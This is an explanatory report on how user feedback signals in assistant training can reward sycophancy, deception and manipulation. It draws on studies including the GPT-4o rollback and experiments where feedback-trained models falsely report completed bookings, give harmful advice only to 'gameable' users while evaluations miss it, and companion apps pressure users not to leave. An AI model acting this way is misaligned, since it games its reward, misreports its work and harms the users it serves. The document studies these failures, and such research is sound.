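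*Echo-N1* uses pairwise comparisons to train for empathy. Its developers, at the company NatureSelect, worried that annotators would choose the replies they would like themselves. A reply that an expressive user would enjoy might feel intrusive to a more reserved one. The developers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each conversation, infer the user's personality and sensitivities, and write five replies ranging from poor to excellent. Gemini then rewrote the weaker ones to produce a "golden" reply. The original annotators checked Gemini's analysis and grades, and the team trained a reward model to prefer the golden reply to the worse ones. During reinforcement learning, the assistant earned a reward only when its reply beat a mediocre one.

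A second reward model learned to tell messages written by people from those written by language models, so that the assistant would sound more human in casual chat. When the developers trained it on messages without their context, it rewarded replies that sounded human but made no sense in the conversation. They fixed this by including the conversation and by swapping users' messages between conversations, so that the reward model had to learn which replies fitted. The developers report that the resulting 32-billion-parameter assistant did far better than the model they started from and beat Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial role-play model, in their evaluation.

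### Comparing reactions with other labels

Meta trained on a single emotional signal, heart reactions, and Tencent also used just one, a mood score. Neither project recorded delight, annoyance and trust separately, so their results can't show whether doing so would help a developer. PERM combines four scores, all supplied by a language model, but only one is about how the user feels.

None of these experiments collected both several emotional reactions and pairwise preferences on the same replies, then trained otherwise identical models on each. The 2019 chatbot study came closest. Jaques and colleagues trained separate bots on different rewards, using the same conversations and training method for each. People then chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The table shows some of the results.

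| Reward | Total of all five ratings | Quality | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's positive sentiment | 15.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Number of words the user typed | 13.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Length of the conversation | 13.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Upvotes and downvotes | 13.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| User's laughter | 13.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The bot trained on sentiment scored 2.4 points higher than the one trained on votes, though the margins of error, about 1.5 points on each total, overlap. Jaques and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely people voted. A program can estimate the sentiment of every message, so the sentiment bot had far more feedback to learn from, and votes might have done better if there had been more of them. The bot trained on laughter, also an emotional reaction, did no better overall than the one trained on votes. It seemed empathetic but had one of the lowest scores for quality. The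 votes were binary labels on single messages, so the study doesn't compare emotion with pairwise preferences.

PERM's researchers compared their method with training the same starting model using Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading general-purpose reward model of the kind that developers usually train on preference pairs. The resulting model scored 62.3 on EQ-Bench3, slightly above RLVER's 61.8 and well below PERM's 66.6. In the human study, participants preferred PERM overall to this model 72.2% of the time on the harder scenarios. On everyday conversations, they split evenly over which was more empathetic. PERM's detailed scoring for empathy may explain its advantage, but those scores came from GPT-4o mini rather than from people's reactions, and the preferences came from a different set of replies.

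A small experiment by Meta helps narrow down why its heart-trained assistants behaved differently. Han and colleagues took pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad depending on whether annotators had preferred it. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. Rating single replies instead of comparing two is therefore unlikely to explain the goodbyes and the cheerfulness. The remaining possible explanations are that hearts express a feeling and that they come from the minority of users who choose to send them. Meta could have separated these by asking annotators to send hearts, or by asking its users to compare replies.

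## Which kinds of feedback produce sycophancy?

An assistant can become sycophantic even if the people rating it are mostly sensible. They only have to reward agreement slightly more than correction, because training enlarges the difference.

### How a slight tilt grows

Suppose an assistant agrees with users' false claims in 20% of its replies and corrects them in the other 80%. Raters who compare the two kinds of reply choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score gap of $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal trained model agrees with the false claims in 65% of its replies.

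Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with a false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those replies, and $m_0$ the average over the rest. In the notation used here, training changes the share of agreeing replies by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

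Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The change is small if the starting model almost always corrects the user, since $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. In the example, a model that agreed in 1% of its replies would end up agreeing in 7%.

Light training (a large $\beta$) makes agreeing replies more common if they score higher on average than corrections. With heavier training (a smaller $\beta$), a few unusually high scores can make agreeing replies more common even if their average is lower. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the most charming 10% score 0.5, so agreeing replies average 0.05. With $\beta$ at 1, training makes them slightly rarer, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 it multiplies their odds by almost six.

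The tilt in the scores comes from the labels. If the reward model fits those labels well, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting replies depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. Raters can favour agreement in most pairs without producing a sycophantic reward. For example, they might choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The average log-odds are then negative, so light training reduces agreement.

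To find out how often reward models favour agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Optimising for human preferences can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy.

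They also derive a fix, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$. In the first example this is 0.20, the size of the original gap. But a developer needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and an assistant in training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

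### Agreement in pairwise labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tilt in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of pairwise preferences. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used the results to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Being more truthful also raised a reply's chance of being chosen. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, but the example above shows that an advantage of 5 points can be enough.

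When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to select replies or train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) offers a possible reason. Agreeing with a false claim and praising the user correspond to separate patterns inside language models, and changing one can leave the other unchanged. A developer who removes excessive praise may therefore still have an assistant that agrees with false claims.

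Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model to score replies to a version of each conversation in which the user had explicitly asked for the truth. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies this way gave more truthful answers than using scores from the original conversations, so the reward model could evidently detect some of the falsehoods it was rewarding.

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, and a dataset can favour agreement because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate sycophancy from justified agreement. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid, then grade the replies from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation.

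They applied this to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers imagined they had written the request and chose the more helpful reply. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website chose between replies from different models. Community Alignment, a dataset designed for studying differences in values, contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

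| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, so these numbers don't support the idea that people simply like flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that data full of valid claims could teach a reward model to favor agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

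The datasets differ most on invalid moral claims, such as a user's defence of something indefensible. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured responses that validated these claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured responses that challenged them. All the datasets contain pairwise preferences, so the format alone doesn't determine how much sycophancy they reward.

### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

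In the best-known case of sycophancy, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with other changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

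Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of the tests used to approve launches measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive evaluations and A/B test, despite the testers' concerns.

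The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

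In OpenAI's early assessment, the thumbs reward was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. To see how this can happen, suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the ideal trained model writes the honest reply 20 times as often. A thumbs reward narrows the gap by 0.2, and another change narrows it by 0.15. With either change alone, the honest reply is still at least 2.7 times as common. With both, the flattering reply scores 0.05 higher and becomes about 65% more common than the honest one.

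Memory may also contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory worsen it in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models and found that, without any change in training, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used ChatGPT, and flattery may raise all three among users who enjoy it. The new training reward also included thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would do well on that part of the test.

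### What sycophantic replies do to the people who rate them

Experiments on personal advice show the same mismatch between ratings and effects. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

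The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total, two of which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported in a preprint with the same title. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. Half got a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half got one that didn't.

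People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic AI reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher across the three experiments. They trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites similar results, in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased.

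In the live conversations, participants rated the sycophantic assistant's quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. The margin of error suggests that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If so, and if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random participant from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the first example. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward an assistant for making people less likely to apologise.

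Cheng and colleagues only compared replies that endorsed the user's actions with replies that disapproved of them. They had no neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as endorsement. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for praise. In either case, an assistant trained on the ratings would learn to avoid criticism.

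### Does it matter who gives the feedback?

Unlike an annotator, the cheese-seller has a stake in the plan. He or she also holds a mistaken belief, which the assistant should correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies. If they are right, that is a reason to have someone else do the labelling. Whether to do so is an open question that Lambert attributes to Schulman.

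The Meta comparison fits the conjecture. Chatbot Arena's users favoured validation of invalid moral claims far more than Community Alignment's annotators did, although both groups chose between replies. When the stakes rose, Arena's users favoured agreement more, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were only playing the user, favoured it less. The approval of the GPT-4o update also came from users, and the A/B tests included side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

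This evidence is suggestive at best, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the replies. Across all claims, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than Arena's users did. A convincing test would have prompt writers and independent annotators label the same replies, using both comparisons and thumbs ratings, but none of these studies did that. On this evidence, the choice of rater probably matters more than the choice between thumbs ratings and comparisons.

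Independent annotators can also be biased, and checking whether they agree with one another may not reveal it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can affect the state of many raters and bias their labels in the same direction, so the labels still agree.

The feedback format could still make some difference. A cheese-seller who gives reply B a thumbs up has seen only the praise, but one who compares it with reply A has to read about the $34 cost of each box before choosing, and might choose differently.

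### Warmth

Users' emotional reactions can also reward warmth, as suggested by the cheerful tone of the assistants Meta trained on heart reactions. If warmth makes an assistant less accurate, training on these reactions could encourage sycophancy even when no user means to reward agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of warmth without using feedback. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

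The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

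The warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user suggested a wrong answer, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who was feeling down asked whether the Earth was flat and said they thought it was. The original model corrected them, but the warm one offered sympathy and told them they were right.

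To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. The researchers suggest that models learn the connection between warmth and error from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind.

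Their experiments show what can happen when a model imitates warm replies, not when it is trained on a reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to testing reward training when they trained a small Llama model with a language model as the judge. Some versions of the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy or supportiveness, and matching versions played them down. Emphasising these values increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. This effect is modest, particularly since the researchers had searched for values likely to cause sycophancy. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

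In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. Endorsement made people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make amends, whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. A friendly tone made no significant difference to either outcome.

### Can an assistant be both warm and accurate?

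In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth caused the errors. They rebuilt the training data with more conversations (15,870) and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies and, separately, on warm rewrites. The original replies did about as much damage as the rewrites. On a test of common misconceptions, for instance, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They conclude that most of the harm came from training on conversations that didn't resemble the test questions.

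This is a fair objection, but it doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier study kept their accuracy after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. The two studies used different amounts of data, and the cold models were much larger, so both results could be right.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that matched the task types in their tests. One version used a warm tone throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when the user was pushing a false view, and warm for emotional support. The table shows the results on a test of honesty, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states without pressure. Higher scores are better.

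| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

These results partly support the study that Shi and colleagues set out to criticise. Warmth in every situation lowered honesty in all three models, and varying the tone avoided much of the loss. A model can evidently learn to be warm with someone who is grieving and firm with someone who is wrong. But the training did little to reduce sycophancy. Llama resisted the user's view in only 9.6% of answers, up from 3.7%.

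When the researchers added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the test questions, the models trained on the smaller dataset became more honest and slightly less sycophantic, the opposite of what one would expect from Ibrahim and colleagues' findings on sadness. But their accuracy on medical reasoning mostly fell.

When the training signal is a reward, the result seems to depend on what else the developer rewards. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a model with a reward based mainly on empathy, with additional terms for length and reply quality. The model became more empathetic, but less honest and worse at recalling facts. *EmoLLM*, whose reward also covered factual reliability, avoided that loss. However, the two projects used different models and tests, and Shi and colleagues' result comes from a single training run.

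## Which kinds of feedback reward manipulation of the user?

A user's rating depends partly on their mood, what they know and what they want when they give it, and the assistant's replies can change all three. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by changing the user, without giving a better reply. This differs from sycophancy, which can win approval without changing the user.

### Four routes to a better rating

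An assistant could manipulate the cheese-seller in at least four ways. It could lift the seller's mood by talking about magazine covers and early retirement. It could hide a failure by claiming to have checked the shipping rates when the courier's website was down. It could steer the seller towards a choice that feels good immediately, such as announcing the launch tonight, and get high ratings while the excitement lasts. Or it could make the seller so dependent on it that they stop asking anyone else for advice.

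The table shows when each kind of feedback would reward each route.

| Feedback | Altering mood | Hiding failures | Steering choices | Creating dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's felt emotion | Directly | If the failure would upset the user | If the choice feels good at once | If attachment makes replies feel better |
| User's thumbs up or down | If a good mood makes ratings kinder | Until the user finds out | If the user rates before the costs arrive | If attached users rate more kindly |
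| Time spent and return visits | If the mood keeps the user typing, even in anger | If the failure would drive the user away | If the choice leads to more chat | Directly |
| Outside annotator's comparison | Only through how the reply reads | If the annotator can't check | Hardly, since the annotator doesn't act on the advice | Hardly, since the annotator has no bond with the assistant |

A reward for the user's felt emotion is the easiest to raise by changing the user's mood, because it measures that mood directly. An annotator comparing two replies may also prefer a stirring one to a dull one, but a reply can be preferred without improving the annotator's mood. Pairwise preferences offer no better protection against hidden failures, though, if the annotator sees only the text, because that annotator is as easy to fool as the user.

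Pairwise comparisons offer some protection against manipulation, even when users make the comparisons themselves. If an earlier compliment has put the seller in a generous mood, both replies will seem better. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so an equal boost to both has no effect. A thumbs up or a mood score would include that boost. The protection fails if the assistant has changed what the seller wants, because that can change which reply the seller prefers.

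### Training on users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from users they call "gameable", who can be won over by harmful means. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had it talk with simulated users in four settings.

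In the therapy setting, users described a harmful urge, such as to use drugs again, and rewarded the assistant for supporting it. In the political setting, they rewarded agreement with their views. In the booking setting, the assistant tried to make a reservation, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation.

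In each round of training, the researchers simulated thousands of conversations, and a language model rated the assistant's replies as the user would. They labeled the best-rated sixteenth thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down, then trained the assistant on these labels with KTO, the method for unpaired good and bad examples. They used the new version in the next round and continued until the ratings stopped rising.

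The original model behaved well except for some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The therapy model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that taking a small dose before a critic's visit was fine. The political model praised Stalin when a user asked whether violence was sometimes necessary.

Those two cases are extreme sycophancy, since the users had made clear what they wanted to hear. The other two settings produced deception and manipulation. The booking model told a couple that it had reserved a table for their anniversary when it hadn't. At other times it carried on as if no error had occurred, or suggested that the trip might not be a good idea. The advice model learned to leave out the dangers of harmful choices, which made users more likely to choose them. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip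 a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, then congratulated the patient for feeling free.

When the researchers asked the trained models to write out their reasoning before replying, a few wrote openly about exploiting the user. Much more often, the models argued that the harmful advice was good for the user.

### Why 2% of users can be enough

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward an assistant for encouraging them to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, some of whom still rewarded validation while the rest preferred compassionate but firm advice. The assistant also received a short "memory" of each user, which described those who rewarded validation as gullible or dependent on their therapist's advice.

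Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while treating the others properly. In one test, two versions of a user called Mateo sent the same message about shouting at his staff and his wife. The model told the independent Mateo to look for the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his family and staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

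Such a small share can matter because the standard training objective is optimized separately for each prompt. The memory is part of the prompt, so the number of other users doesn't affect the ideal reply to a gameable user. Suppose a harmful reply scores 0.5 higher than a good one with gameable users and 0.5 lower with everyone else, the starting model writes it 1% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal trained model then writes it 60% of the time for gameable users and less than 0.01% of the time for the others. Without the memory, the model could respond only to the average score across users, and the harmful reply would almost disappear for everyone.

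In that example, the overall rate of harmful replies rises only from 1% to 1.2%, so a developer who checked a random sample would probably not notice the change. In real training, a model needs enough examples from gameable users to learn the pattern, but if those users account for 2% of a million rated conversations, they supply 20,000 examples.

In further experiments where half the users were gameable, the model could also learn to distinguish the two groups by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in their first messages, or by a second message when the first gave no clue. This was slightly harder in some of these cases. Outside annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. The main exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves, as they do in some datasets.

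### Tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two of the sycophancy tests that Sharma, Tong and colleagues used in 2023, and a standard test for toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback on the user's work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
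| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests partly detected the therapy and political models trained entirely on gameable users. They showed no change in the model that lied about bookings, and the advice model looked better than before training. The model that targeted 2% of users also looked normal, which makes sense because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off its harmful behaviour.

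The safeguards the researchers tried helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares removing manipulative behaviours one at a time to whack-a-mole, because the feedback still rewards others.

### But the users were simulated

The obvious objection is that no real person gave this feedback. The researchers wrote the instructions that made gameable users reward validation, so it's unsurprising that validation earned rewards.

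Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, given the result with 2%. They argue that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human annotators' feedback led to similar effects in lower-stakes tasks.

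This is a good reply to the complaint that most people aren't like the simulated users, but it's less convincing about the minority who are. An assistant could learn to target real gameable users only if they rated replies often enough, consistently rewarded harmful ones and were recognisable from what the assistant knew about them. The simulation guaranteed all three conditions, whereas real users rarely give a thumbs up or thumbs down. The booking result depends less on unusual users, because anyone might thank an assistant for a reservation they believe exists.

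### What Claude's users rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related harms in real use. They had language models classify the "disempowerment potential" of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The term means a risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, adopt the assistant's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their own values.

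A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two severe risks were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

In the worst cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, or wrote series of romantic messages for users to send. The users had usually asked for this, so most of these conversations look more like sycophancy and growing dependence than like an assistant manipulating an unwilling person.

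The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that the harm had already happened, users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its judgements against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude said things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs down can therefore record a harm that the user has noticed, but users who still hold a false belief have no reason to give one.

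These ratings don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They took 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common, so this reward model seems safer than users' raw ratings.

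### "Before you go"

Companies whose apps offer an artificial friend or partner make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six of these apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly and then said it was leaving.

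Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. These replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, claims to need the user, and descriptions of physically holding the user back. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used such pressure, so companion apps evidently don't have to.

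The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent another 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other tactics also kept people longer than the polite farewell, but not by as much. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

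The hook made people more curious but left their expected enjoyment of continuing about the same, so enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. More forceful tactics provoked anger, and people wrote back to object or to repeat that they were leaving. A reward based on time or message counts would favour both the hook and the forceful tactics. A reward for enjoyment wouldn't favour the hook, and a penalty for anger would discourage the forceful tactics. In this case, recording several emotions could be safer than measuring engagement, unless the developer decided that curiosity was a good feeling and rewarded it.

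Asking users what they think of the app would also miss some manipulation. In another experiment, people rated how likely they would be to stop using an app after seeing one of these farewells. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral farewell, 74 for physical restraint and 70 for a companion that claimed to need the user. The curiosity hook, the most effective tactic, scored 43, so it didn't detectably make people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

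The study doesn't show that training on feedback taught the apps to behave this way, since their developers could have written instructions or characters that encouraged it. Williams and colleagues cite Chai as a company that has trained chatbots for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. Different rewards can also have opposite effects at the same point in a conversation. Meta's assistant, trained on heart reactions, learned to say goodbye too often.

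### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Changing people can also be harder than these studies suggest. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some began to receive a version with hidden instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

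Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, answers shifted by about 1 percentage point, and the margin of error included zero. Other participants had a single conversation with an assistant that argued openly, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and never mentioned it to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages and were no more persuaded. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

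This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change millions of people's politics with a hidden instruction, but weaker evidence about manipulation for better ratings. An assistant trained on feedback doesn't need to introduce a new subject, because the user has already raised a decision they care about, and the effect only has to last until they rate the reply. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that covertly favoured it, opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as in the main experiment. The researchers also changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas training can make a model more persuasive.

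In a side test, a public reward model, used as a stand-in for users' preferences, scored covertly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training on such a reward would push a persuasive assistant towards covert persuasion, although the test didn't compare either kind with neutral replies.

### When feedback changes what people want

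An assistant can change what people want without manipulating them, as teachers and therapists do, often with good results. But feedback can't show whether a change was good if the change also affected the feedback.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this problem precise. They write the reward as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change $\theta$. If the person judges each moment as they experience it, training maximises, in slightly simplified notation,

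$$R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(s_2, a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_H, a_H)$$

where $s_1$ is the situation at the first step, $a_1$ is the assistant's action, $\theta_1$ is the person's state of mind at that step and $H$ is the number of steps that training takes into account.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one he sees at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If training maximizes the total over at least three steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob, even though he would have objected at the start.

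Adding up a user's emotional reactions over a conversation comes close to this objective. Rating the whole conversation at the end is riskier still, because the user judges it only after the assistant has influenced them. The assistant can then be rewarded for converting Bob in a single step. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human preferences resembles rating at the end, because people judge a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them. RLVER, a Tencent project that used a simulated user's final mood as the reward, resembles it even more closely.

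Scoring only the immediate effect of each reply removes the reward for slowly influencing the user, but it still rewards quick tricks. Clickbait, for example, gets a good reaction now and reduces trust later, so a system optimized for immediate reactions will choose it. Scoring longer-term effects would take the lost trust into account, but it would also reward the system for gradually changing the user's views to get better reactions.

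Training could instead use only the preferences that people had at the start. This protects Bob if he begins as a sceptic, but if he begins as a believer, it rewards the assistant for keeping him one. A therapy chatbot trained this way might keep encouraging a client's unhealthy habits of thought after the client had begun to doubt them. Original preferences can also reward unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to become a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant serving his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

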